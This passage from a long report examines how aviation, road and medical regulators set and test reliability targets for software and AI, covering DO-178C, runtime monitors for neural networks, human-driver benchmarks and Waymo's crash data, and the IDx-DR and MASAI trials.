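where n is the number of successes so far. For ten successes this is 11/12, so there is still an 8% chance that the next program will fall short. It also assumes that the new program resembles the old ones, and engineers have no accepted way to measure how similar two programs are.

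Some defenders of DO-178 reply that regulators are right not to demand 10^-9 for software, since nobody can demonstrate it. This explains why software has no numerical target but doesn't show that the DO-178 process is an adequate substitute. Aviation's safety record is a better defence. The FAA has kept the old probability limits because aircraft designed carefully and within those limits have remained acceptably safe in service. This record is good evidence for the whole approach when manufacturers change their designs gradually, but weaker evidence for a new kind of software.

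Rushby and colleagues, who include Littlewood and Strigini themselves, offer a more interesting reply. Software doesn't wear out, so a program with no dangerous faults will never fail dangerously, however long it flies. On this view, careful development doesn't make failures rarer by some measurable amount. It makes people more confident that there are no dangerous faults at all. If p is the probability that the program has none, and f is its chance of failing on each flight if it does have some, then

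chance of n flights without failure = p + (1 − p) × (1 − f)^n

As the number of flights grows, software with dangerous faults becomes less likely to complete them all without failure, but the probability that the software has no such faults stays the same. An assessor who can justify 99% confidence that it has none can therefore expect at least a 99% chance of completing any number of flights without failure. No feasible amount of testing could support such a claim on its own.

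### What earlier evidence can add

An assessor may have some idea of p but usually knows very little about f. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) explains how conservative Bayesian inference handles this. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then considers every set of detailed assumptions consistent with those beliefs and takes the most pessimistic result.

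Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a program has no dangerous faults, and it then completes 1,000 test flights without a failure. With the most pessimistic value of f each time, the formula gives these results for the flights that follow:

| Further flights | Lowest chance of no failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97% |
| 10,000 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 90% |

Without the test flights, the lowest chance would be 90% in every row. The tests raise it a lot for the near future but hardly at all over the life of a fleet, where it depends almost entirely on the assessor's original 90%.

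Rushby and colleagues suggest that this is how aircraft certification works in practice. The Airbus A320 family had made over 62 million flights when they wrote, while flight tests before certification might number about 1,000. Such tests can't justify confidence in 62 million flights. But at first a regulator needs confidence only in the next six months, when few aircraft of the new type will be flying. If nothing goes wrong, those flights help justify confidence in the following six months with a larger fleet, and so on.

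This plausibly explains how confidence grows, but it means the first passengers help supply the evidence. The method also needs a realistic value for p. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers how many of 100 programs that met a group of objectives would ever fail because of the kind of fault those objectives address. They also propose counting programs in service that have never failed in that way, and acknowledge that both approaches have weaknesses. According to Littlewood and Strigini, the industry still wasn't recording in 2011 how often a mathematically "proved" property of a program turned out to be false.

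The results can also be less conservative than they seem. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) warns that an assumption that is pessimistic for one claim may not be pessimistic for another. The usual calculation assumes that failures on different occasions are independent, and the paper cites work showing that even small departures from independence can change the answer significantly.

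Software updates also make reliability harder to demonstrate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have found ways to carry over some confidence from one version of self-driving software to the next. One of these methods assumes that the update improved the software, which is often what an assessor needs to establish.

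### Why neural networks don't fit

DO-178C works best when engineers can explain why each piece of code is there. A neural network that finds the runway in a camera image may contain millions of numbers, all set during training. Engineers can write a requirement such as "find the runway in light rain", but they can't identify which numbers fulfil it or show that the rest do nothing unwanted.

Some of the usual tests are also much less informative for networks. A typical network carries out nearly the same calculations on every image, so a few test images may run almost every line of code. Testers still learn little about what the network will do with an unfamiliar image.

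The network's measured accuracy doesn't by itself show whether it meets an hourly failure target, because errors are counted per image or per obstacle. The equivalent rate per hour depends heavily on where the system operates, as *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) shows. A detector that misses one obstacle in 1,000 fails 0.06 times an hour if it encounters an obstacle every minute, but only 0.001 times an hour if it encounters one every hour.

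The target is much harder to meet for a network that processes ten images a second. If any wrong answer could cause a catastrophe, the network could make only one error in 36 trillion images. In practice, a single wrong answer is usually harmless if the network gets the next image right. The danger is a long run of errors. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so a network that gets one wrong will probably get the next one wrong too.

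The reply from Rushby and colleagues doesn't help much here either, because it relies on a realistic chance that the software has no dangerous faults. A network that misses the runway in one in 1,000 test images clearly has faults, and the remaining question is how often they will matter.

Regulators have started to adapt the process to machine learning. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a second edition of its concept paper on AI, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. EASA asks for "learning assurance", which extends much of the scrutiny of code to data. Developers define the conditions in which the neural network will operate and show that their data cover those conditions. They test the network on data not used in training, and check that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained. In November 2025 EASA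 opened a consultation on formal guidance for trustworthy AI.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety is a plan rather than a set of requirements. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in use. AI that continues to learn is much harder to approve because the system in the aircraft gradually becomes different from the one engineers tested. The roadmap recommends moving in small steps, starting with uses where a failure would do little harm.

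The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group in 2019 to write a standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. The standard is meant to give developers of learned components an agreed process, as DO-178C does for ordinary software.

These steps should catch many mistakes, such as a training set with no pictures of snow. But they still provide evidence about the process, so the objection to DO-178C applies to them too. Machine learning also lacks a record of decades of safe flights.

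### Putting a limit on the network

Another approach is to design the aircraft so that the network doesn't have to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini recommend this for software in general and suggest making safety monitors as independent as possible of the main control system. A runtime monitor is a simpler device that watches an unpredictable component and overrides it when it goes outside set limits. ASTM F3269, an industry standard for aircraft, describes how to build one around a function too complex to verify fully. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* applies a similar arrangement to road vehicles, with a "doer", a "checker" and a "fallback".

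Researchers have tried such monitors on aircraft that taxi by camera. In a simplified, hypothetical version, a neural network uses the camera images to steer along the painted centre line. The monitor uses satellite navigation and a map, not the camera, to calculate how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is pointing. If either value goes beyond its limit, the monitor disconnects the network and applies the brakes.

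The limit has to leave enough room to stop. Suppose the wheels reach the edge of the taxiway when the aircraft is 6 metres off the line. The aircraft is moving at 5 metres per second (about 10 knots) and pointing 10 degrees towards the edge, the largest angle the monitor allows. The brakes take half a second to act, then slow the aircraft by 2 metres per second every second while it continues straight ahead. The monitor must allow for

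- an error of up to 1 metre in the measured position
- 0.4 metres of sideways movement before the brakes act
- 1.1 metres of sideways movement during braking

which adds up to 2.5 metres. It therefore has to intervene when the measured distance from the line reaches 3.5 metres. At twice the speed, the allowance would be 6.2 metres, more than the space available, so no setting would be safe. The manufacturer would have to limit the speed or the permitted angle. None of this calculation depends on how the network works.

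The monitor also changes how reliable the network must be. Suppose the manufacturer classifies leaving the taxiway as hazardous, so that it may happen at most once in ten million flight hours (10^-7 per hour). If the network steers towards the edge once in 1,000 hours, the monitor and brakes may fail on at most

10^-7 / 10^-3 = 10^-4

or one in 10,000 of those occasions. Engineers could test the claim about the network, because showing that its rate is below one in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without such an error.

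Engineers must then mainly show that the monitor is reliable. They can analyse its sensors and brakes with conventional methods, and they can develop its software under DO-178C because the code is short and every line has a clear purpose. This still doesn't establish a failure probability for the software, but one in 10,000 is within the range that some regulators have been willing to consider. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry allowed no lower figure for safety-critical software.

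The same monitor would not be enough with this network if a failure would be catastrophic. The network would have to make a dangerous error no more than once in 100,000 hours, and demonstrating that would take about 300,000 hours without such an error. Adding a second independent safeguard might be cheaper than that much testing.

If the monitor used the same camera as the network, glare from a wet taxiway could mislead both at once. An error in the map could make the monitor stop an aircraft that the network was steering correctly. A monitor that stops the aircraft too readily could also leave it on a runway where another is about to land.

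Taxiing is an easy case because the aircraft can stop. An aircraft about to land can't, so the fallback would have to be a conventional autopilot or a pilot who climbs away and tries again. The monitor would need to intervene while the aircraft still had enough height and speed to do this. The FAA lets a manufacturer count on the pilots' response only if it doesn't take exceptional skill or strength, and says the time they need to respond should be considered. A pilot who has been watching a reliable network for hours may need longer than one who was flying by hand.

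The monitor also protects only against the dangers its designers thought of. A device that measures the distance from the centre line won't detect a fuel truck parked on it. Radar might detect the truck, but distinguishing it from a harmless sign beside the taxiway could require another neural network, which engineers would also have to show was reliable.

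## Driverless cars and the human driver as the standard

Aviation regulators set a maximum rate of catastrophic failure that is too low to demonstrate by testing. Road regulators have mostly required driverless cars to be at least as safe as a human driver. Millions of people drive every day and the police record many of their crashes, which provides data for the comparison. The standard must also specify which human driver it means, because a car can be safer than the average driver and still be more dangerous than a careful one.

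### The British test

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires a vehicle to pass a "self-driving test" before the transport secretary can authorise it to drive with nobody watching the road. The vehicle must be able to travel "safely", meaning to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally", meaning with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The transport secretary judges this for particular places and circumstances, so a car could pass the test for city streets but fail it for country lanes in snow.

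A Statement of Safety Principles has to explain what counts as acceptably safe. Under the Act, the principles must aim to make the vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer than they would be without the vehicles. Both Houses of Parliament have to approve the statement, and the minister can't authorise any vehicle until the statement takes effect.

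According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, "careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for human drivers.

The government published a draft statement in June 2026 (Department for Transport, *Automated vehicles*, 2026). The draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act allows a higher one. Its ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, responding to hazards, adapting to the weather and interacting safely with emergency services. The consultation ran until 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to reach Parliament in 2027. Until then, companies can apply for permits to run driverless passenger services under a separate scheme. The government laid regulations for that scheme in April (Department for Transport,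 *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*, 2026).

The draft sets no numerical target, such as a required percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. The Department for Transport argues that Britain has too few driverless cars to produce enough data, that crash rates vary between types of road, and that police records are incomplete in some areas. Crash figures would also arrive too late to help the minister decide whether to authorise a new vehicle. Assessors will therefore look at how the car behaves. Two British agencies have already adapted the framework that driving examiners use to assess people. For automated lane-keeping, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more exact standard, based on a driver skilled enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

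The Department assumes that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers, but that isn't certain. An examiner can infer a lot from a short drive with a human candidate, because someone who can handle a busy roundabout will almost certainly recognise a fire engine. A machine might drive the same route perfectly and still fail to recognise one. The Act requires the minister to monitor the fleet and report on it every year, which would be a better check on the assumption than the initial test.

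In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne object to the draft's request that vehicles be "considerate around" children, cyclists and disabled people. They think this wording is weaker than the standard it is meant to express, which is driving as safely as a careful and competent person. The technology industry body techUK is more satisfied. Its *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* calls the standard "genuinely demanding" and supports the decision not to set numerical targets.

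### Which human driver?

Before the Act, the Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform in Britain, consulted on whether a driverless car should have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All respondents agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

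A simple example shows how far apart these standards can be. Suppose drunk, exhausted or distracted people drive 5% of all miles and crash ten times as often per mile as everyone else. If the careful drivers' crash rate is 1, the average rate is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

A car that matched the average would therefore crash 45% more often than a careful driver. It would make the roads safer if it took drunk people home, but more dangerous if it replaced careful drivers.

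An idealised driver is a stricter standard still. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has built a computer model of one called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". The modelled driver is never drunk or distracted but needs time to react. In 2022 Waymo's researchers tested the model on a small set of reconstructed fatal crashes from Arizona, putting it in place of a driver responding to someone else's mistake. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The results suggest that attention alone would prevent many fatal crashes. They are weaker evidence that the software beats an ideal driver, because there were few crashes and Waymo ran the simulations itself.

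### The UN regulation and US policy

The UN's forum for vehicle rules approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026. The rules require a driverless car to be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver", according to the Department for Transport. The manufacturer must make a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts with a single performance figure. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists other requirements, including audited safety management, credible test environments and continued monitoring of cars in use.

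The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The version for that agreement is Regulation No. 185. The United Nations (2026) notified members of it on 30 July, and it will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth object. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. All three voted for that agreement's version, as UNECE's *ADS* (2026) records, but the vote didn't make it American law.

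Regulators are still working out how to apply the comparison with a careful driver. According to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), Britain proposed guidance in May 2026 under which manufacturers would explain their own method, whether they compare the car with a reference driver or judge its behaviour. Two companies could then meet the same requirement with different evidence. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) reports that Japan has asked for a review of systems in which one AI model does everything from processing camera images to deciding when to brake, because it may be hard to find out why such a system crashed.

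The United States has no federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) plans to write one based on "behavioral competencies", each with a test, and wants to finish before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) quotes NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, as saying manufacturers should be able to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements". The US Department of Transportation also promises these standards in its national strategy, described in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* (September 2026). NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027.

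A fixed list of tests with a clear pass or fail would be easier to enforce than a comparison with a careful driver. But companies could prepare for tests they knew in advance, and the list can leave out the situation that causes the next accident.

Congress may adopt a human benchmark for driverless trucks. On 22 May a House committee voted 62 to 2 for a bill that would require manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a driverless truck is at least as safe as a human-driven one, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026). The Department of Transportation would have two years to write the standard. "Human-driven" is a looser benchmark than "careful and competent" because it could include tired drivers. The bill would also require specific skills, such as recognising school buses (FreightWaves, *BUILD America 250 Act hands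 AV trucks a fed framework*).

### How many miles it takes

In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If the cars killed nobody, the distance needed for 95% confidence would be

−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

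This is another application of the rule of three. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance.

The cars will eventually kill someone, so a more realistic test has to allow for deaths. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, showing that they are safer would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show whether the cars are safe enough before they go on sale.

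A large safety advantage is much easier to detect. If driverless cars' true death rate were 80% below the human one, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it. Human drivers would cause around six deaths over that distance, and the driverless cars would have an 87% chance of causing two or fewer, which would be convincing evidence that they were safer.

Injuries are more common than deaths, so researchers can compare driverless cars with human drivers on injuries long before they can on deaths. Kalra and Paddock found that driverless cars would need to drive only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that their injury rate is no worse than the human one. Researchers can't assume that injuries and deaths fall by the same proportion, though, because a car might avoid many low-speed collisions and still make a rare mistake at high speed.

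### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the most detailed evidence so far. A peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to the end of January 2025.

The researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of how far people drive in the same areas. They matched the types of vehicle and road, and gave more weight to areas where Waymo drove most. They also adjusted for injury crashes that people don't report to the police. For Waymo's crashes, they used the reports that companies must file with NHTSA.

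The crash counts included crashes regardless of fault. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Such a count includes this crash even though the Waymo did nothing to cause it.

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with the human benchmark | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
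| Any reported injury, between vehicles at a junction | 96% | 87% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed, between vehicles at a junction | 91% | 76% to 98% |

Waymo also had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists or motorcyclists. The interval for serious injuries is wide because Waymo had only two such crashes, compared with the benchmark's prediction of about 13. Waymo later extended the comparison on its safety website to 127 million miles, up to September 2025, and reported about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes. That is still less than half the distance RAND calculated for a test with no deaths, so these figures can't establish how Waymo's death rate compares with the human one.

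Waymo's employees wrote the paper, and the company supplied the mileage. Outsiders can check the crash reports, but they can't easily check how far the cars drove. A study with the insurer Swiss Re gives some support from different data. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were still 86% and 90% against recent car models with modern safety features, so old cars in the benchmark explain little of the difference. Waymo supplied data for this study too, so it isn't fully independent.

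The injury figures may make Waymo's cars look safer than they are, because a Waymo driving to its next customer has nobody inside to hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one occupant. Empty cars can't explain the fall in pedestrian injuries or airbag deployments. The results also come from four cities with little snow, and mostly from streets rather than freeways, so they are weak evidence of how safely the cars would drive on a freeway in heavy snow.

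The benchmark is an average, so it includes drunk and distracted drivers. The next table shows how much this could matter. It uses the earlier example for careful drivers and assumes that an idealised driver would have 60% fewer serious crashes than average. Both figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Comparator | Crash rate (average = 100) | Waymo, if the 85% reduction is right | Waymo, if the true reduction is 39% |
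|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 100 | 85% fewer | 39% fewer |
| Careful driver | 69 | 78% fewer | 12% fewer |
| Idealised driver | 40 | 62% fewer | 52% more |

On Waymo's best estimate, the car does better than the human driver whichever comparator is used. At the cautious end of the interval, it does only slightly better than a careful driver and worse than an idealised one. The Department for Transport cites Waymo's results as evidence that current driverless cars do better than an "average human driver", but warns that the results may not hold for other companies or for Britain. Under its draft principles, comparison data should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, so a company applying in Britain would need a different benchmark from Waymo's American one.

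### Waymo's approval criteria

Crash records for new software exist only after cars have driven with it, so Waymo needs another way to decide whether to release it. In 2025 it published the twelve criteria it uses. They cover risks including equipment faults, cyberattacks, collisions, traffic violations and danger to pedestrians and cyclists.

Waymo combines several kinds of evidence about collisions. It uses simulations and driving data to predict how often the new software will crash and how badly people will be hurt. It also stages dangerous situations, such as a car pulling out suddenly, on test tracks and in simulation, and compares the software's response with NIEON's. This second test is meant to catch software that responds badly to dangerous situations but still has an excellent average because those situations are rare.

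Applying the criteria together prevents a good result on one from hiding a bad result on another. A car that rarely crashed but often blocked ambulances, for example, should not pass. But outsiders can't tell how demanding the process is, because Waymo has described the criteria without publishing all the thresholds. Waymo's senior staff also decide whether the evidence is sufficient, and they have more reason than an outside reviewer to accept a weak case, because the company earns money by putting cars on the road.

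### The school buses

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, because children may be about to cross. In September 2025 someone in Atlanta filmed a Waymo driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymos between August and early December. At least five came after Waymo updated its software to correct the problem.

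The school district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pickup and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. In December the company recalled about 3,000 vehicles, updating their software but not taking them off the road. Its cars passed more buses in January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

When Waymo announced the recall, it said its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That may well be true, but the complaint was that the cars passed stopped school buses. Human drivers also do this, around 40 million times a school year according to estimates based on one-day counts by bus drivers, and Waymos may even do it less often per mile. Waymo's failures were different because the cars shared the same software.

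Suppose human drivers illegally pass one stopped school bus in 1,000, for various reasons, and a driverless fleet also passes one in 1,000, but always when the bus is on the far side of a wide road at dusk. Children who use such a stop at dusk are in much more danger from the fleet, because every car that comes along will make the same mistake. This is a common-cause failure, and a larger fleet repeats it more often. A test of average performance could easily miss it, since a random sample would need about 3,000 encounters with stopped buses to have a 95% chance of including one failure.

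Shared software should also make mistakes easier to correct, because one update can reach every car, but the update helps only if engineers have found the cause. In Austin, a school police official said that 98% of human drivers ticketed for passing a school bus don't get a second ticket, whereas the Waymos kept passing buses illegally after their update.

Claims Journal reports that Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars obstructing police and other emergency workers, and called this a "functional insufficiency" rather than a rare exception.

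The British Act deals with repeated rule-breaking better than a standard based on the average crash rate would. The minister can suspend an authorisation if a vehicle has committed a traffic infraction, however good the fleet's overall record is. Stopping thousands of cars over a single minor offence would be hard to justify, but 19 similar offences near schoolchildren would be a good reason to restrict the cars until the company showed it had solved the problem.

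### Should machines have to beat people?

In 2017 Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves argued that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would lead to more deaths. They compared a policy that allowed the cars once they were 10% safer than human drivers with policies that waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. They modelled hundreds of possible futures, varying how quickly people adopted the cars and how quickly the cars improved. The early policy saved more lives in nearly all the futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term. In some, the difference was more than half a million lives.

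One argument for using driverless cars early is that they improve with experience, so early use makes later cars safer. The argument is weaker if early crashes turn the public against the technology. Suppose human drivers cause 40,000 deaths a year, and driverless cars take over a tenth of their driving. Cars that are 10% safer would save about 400 lives a year, and cars 90% safer would save 3,600. A backlash that delayed the better cars by one year would therefore cancel nine years of benefit from the early ones.

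Surveys suggest that people want much more than a 10% improvement. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked 499 people in China whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. The risk had to be about a hundred times lower than the current risk on the roads for half the respondents to find it broadly acceptable.

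Azim Shariff and colleagues (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 participants to find the reasons. People tended to distrust algorithms. They also tended to think they drove better than average, so a car that was merely safer than average seemed worse than driving themselves. The researchers warned that these attitudes, which they found hard to change, could delay a technology that saves lives.

These demands are partly rational. Most people can't be safer than the median driver, but someone who never drinks or texts at the wheel may well have a lower risk than average, because the worst drivers raise the average. In the earlier example, such a person would increase their risk by 45% by switching to a driverless car that was only as safe as the average driver. That is a good reason to compare driverless cars with careful drivers, but it doesn't justify asking for cars that are a hundred times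 safer.

Uncertainty is another reason to require driverless cars to be safer than human drivers, not just as safe. A car that appears as safe as a person has roughly an even chance of being worse, and requiring a margin reduces that risk. Medical trials often do the opposite and allow a new treatment to be slightly worse (the next section explains these non-inferiority trials). Shared software also justifies some margin, because a bad update can make every car more dangerous on the same day, which doesn't happen with human drivers.

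The British government objects to a higher standard mainly because the Department for Transport believes that adding to the international requirements would slow authorisation and postpone the safety benefits. Industry respondents also told the Department that nobody has defined a standard above "careful and competent" or shown how to measure it. But the Department's call for evidence produced no clear definition of "careful and competent" either. Some respondents considered that standard unambitious, given what the technology can do. A survey by the consultancy DG Cities found that a higher standard could significantly increase public support, which might speed up adoption later.

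A regulator can reduce this conflict by limiting the number of cars at first. Mondaq reports that NHTSA has allowed Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years. If all 5,000 drove 50,000 miles a year, they would cover 250 million miles annually, close to RAND's figure for a test without deaths. The regulator could then require stronger evidence before allowing a larger fleet. In the meantime, a software fault could affect at most 5,000 cars.

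## Medical AI in diagnosis, screening and prescription renewal

Researchers can often evaluate medical AI sooner than driverless cars, which need hundreds of millions of miles before anyone can compare their death rate with that of human drivers. They can check an AI system's diagnoses against a better test or randomly assign patients to care with or without it. Researchers and regulators still have to decide what result is good enough. For an eye test, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted minimum scores fixed in advance. Researchers in Sweden tested whether AI-supported breast screening was at most a set margin worse than ordinary screening. Officials in Utah are letting an AI system renew prescriptions and plan to loosen doctors' supervision of it in stages.

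### A fixed minimum for an eye test

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, diabetic retinopathy, is the main cause of blindness among working-age Americans. Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as recommended.

Staff at an ordinary doctor's surgery can use IDx-DR to test for diabetic retinopathy. An operator photographs both eyes, and the software analyses the images without a doctor having to look at them. It reports that it has detected more than mild disease, that it hasn't, or that the images aren't good enough.

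*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx's eye-diagnosis software on 900 people at ten American primary care practices. The operators had never photographed an eye and had four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes, and three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

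The device had to show a sensitivity above 75% and a specificity above 77.5%, with the whole 95% confidence interval for each above its threshold.

| Measure | Floor | Level planned for | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 75% | 85% | 87.2% | 81.8% to 91.2% |
| Specificity | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The device passed, and in April 2018 the FDA authorised it as the first AI system in any field of medicine to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images.

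The IDx-DR trial shows that the device's true sensitivity is above 75%, but not that it is above 85%. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the device exceeded its 85% goal for sensitivity, which is true of the estimate, but the confidence interval starts at 81.8%. To pass, a device had to detect about 161 of the 198 diseased patients, and IDx-DR detected 173. A device with a true sensitivity of 80% would have passed roughly one time in three.

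### Why 75%?

According to the paper, the planned levels reflected regulatory requirements and the number of patients the researchers expected to enrol. The paper doesn't derive the floors from the number of missed cases patients could tolerate. It cites earlier studies in which eye specialists examining patients directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73%. The sensitivity floor was slightly above the highest of these.

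There are reasons to accept a lower figure here than for a bomb-detection dog. A specialist examines everyone the device refers, so a false alert leads to an extra visit rather than unnecessary treatment. Retinopathy also usually develops slowly, so the device has another chance to detect a missed case if the patient returns a year later, though whatever caused the first miss may well cause another.

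The number of cases found also depends on how many people can get tested. If 45 of every 100 people with the disease see a specialist who detects 73% of cases, about 33 are found. If 80 of the 100 instead have a test with 87% sensitivity at their usual doctor's surgery, about 70 are found.

Most of the patients the device missed had less serious disease. It flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, including all 16 with the most advanced form, but only 16 of the 19 in whom a separate scan found swelling at the centre of the retina.

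A negative result does not mean the eye is healthy. The researchers designed the trial only for diabetic eye disease, and the device did not flag six of the 11 patients with a possible sign of glaucoma.

### Unreadable images and results in practice

A device can look more accurate if its makers leave out the patients it can't assess. The main analysis covered 819 of the 892 people who completed the trial. It left out 40 who had no complete grading from the specialist centre and 33 whose images the software rejected.

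As a worst case, the researchers assumed that the software had been wrong on all 40. Sensitivity fell to 80.7%, but the lower end of its interval, 76.7%, was still above the floor.

Ten of the 33 people with rejected images had the disease. If those ten count as missed, the device detected 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. If the surgery sends everyone with unreadable images to a specialist, 183 of the 208 are referred, or 88%. The device's value depends partly on what the staff do when it produces no result. Cloudy lenses were much more common among the people left out of the analysis, so a surgery with many elderly patients should expect more unreadable images.

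The trial also shows how much a laboratory test can overstate a device's sensitivity. An almost identical version had a sensitivity of 97% on a standard set of images, ten points higher than in the trial. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the difference partly to novice photographers and partly to the stricter comparison, since the specialist centre's pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina as the device's.

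Later results have been broadly similar to the trial's. The review *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study that found a sensitivity of 79% to 91% and a specificity of 85% to 94%, depending on the grading standard. A regulator who sets a fixed minimum for either measure must therefore also specify who decides which patients have the disease, and how. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker accepts liability for the device by contract, which is unusual, and reports that over 1,000 clinics have it.

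### No worse than two radiologists

Breast screening already works fairly well, and the MASAI trial in Sweden tested whether AI would make it worse. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, but software selected which ones needed a second reader and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammography screening or a control group between April 2021 and December 2022. After they excluded 19 women, the AI group had 53,043 and the control group had 52,872, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

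*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) uses interval cancers as its main measure. It defines them as cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last round. This is a better measure of harm than the number of cancers found. Screening finds some cancers that would never have made the woman ill, so a method can find more cancers without helping anyone.

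A trial can't prove that two methods are exactly equal, because there is always some uncertainty left. Researchers instead choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest deterioration they are prepared to accept, and try to rule out anything worse. ReachMD gives MASAI's margin as 20%. The AI method would pass if the whole confidence interval for this ratio lay below 1.20:

interval cancer rate with AI / interval cancer rate without AI

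The interval cancer rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 82 cancers against 93 (HealthDay, 2026). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the AI method passed narrowly. The result did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1.

The trial was also harder to pass than a 20% margin suggests. The uncertainty in the ratio depends on the number of cancers, and the standard error of its logarithm is roughly

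√(1/82 + 1/93) = 0.15

With so few cancers, the observed ratio had to be below about 0.90 for the top of the confidence interval to stay under 1.20. The AI group therefore needed about 10% fewer interval cancers than the control group to show that its rate wasn't 20% higher. If the two methods had been equal, the trial would have passed only about one time in four.

Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. Combined with the number of interval cancers, these figures imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group.

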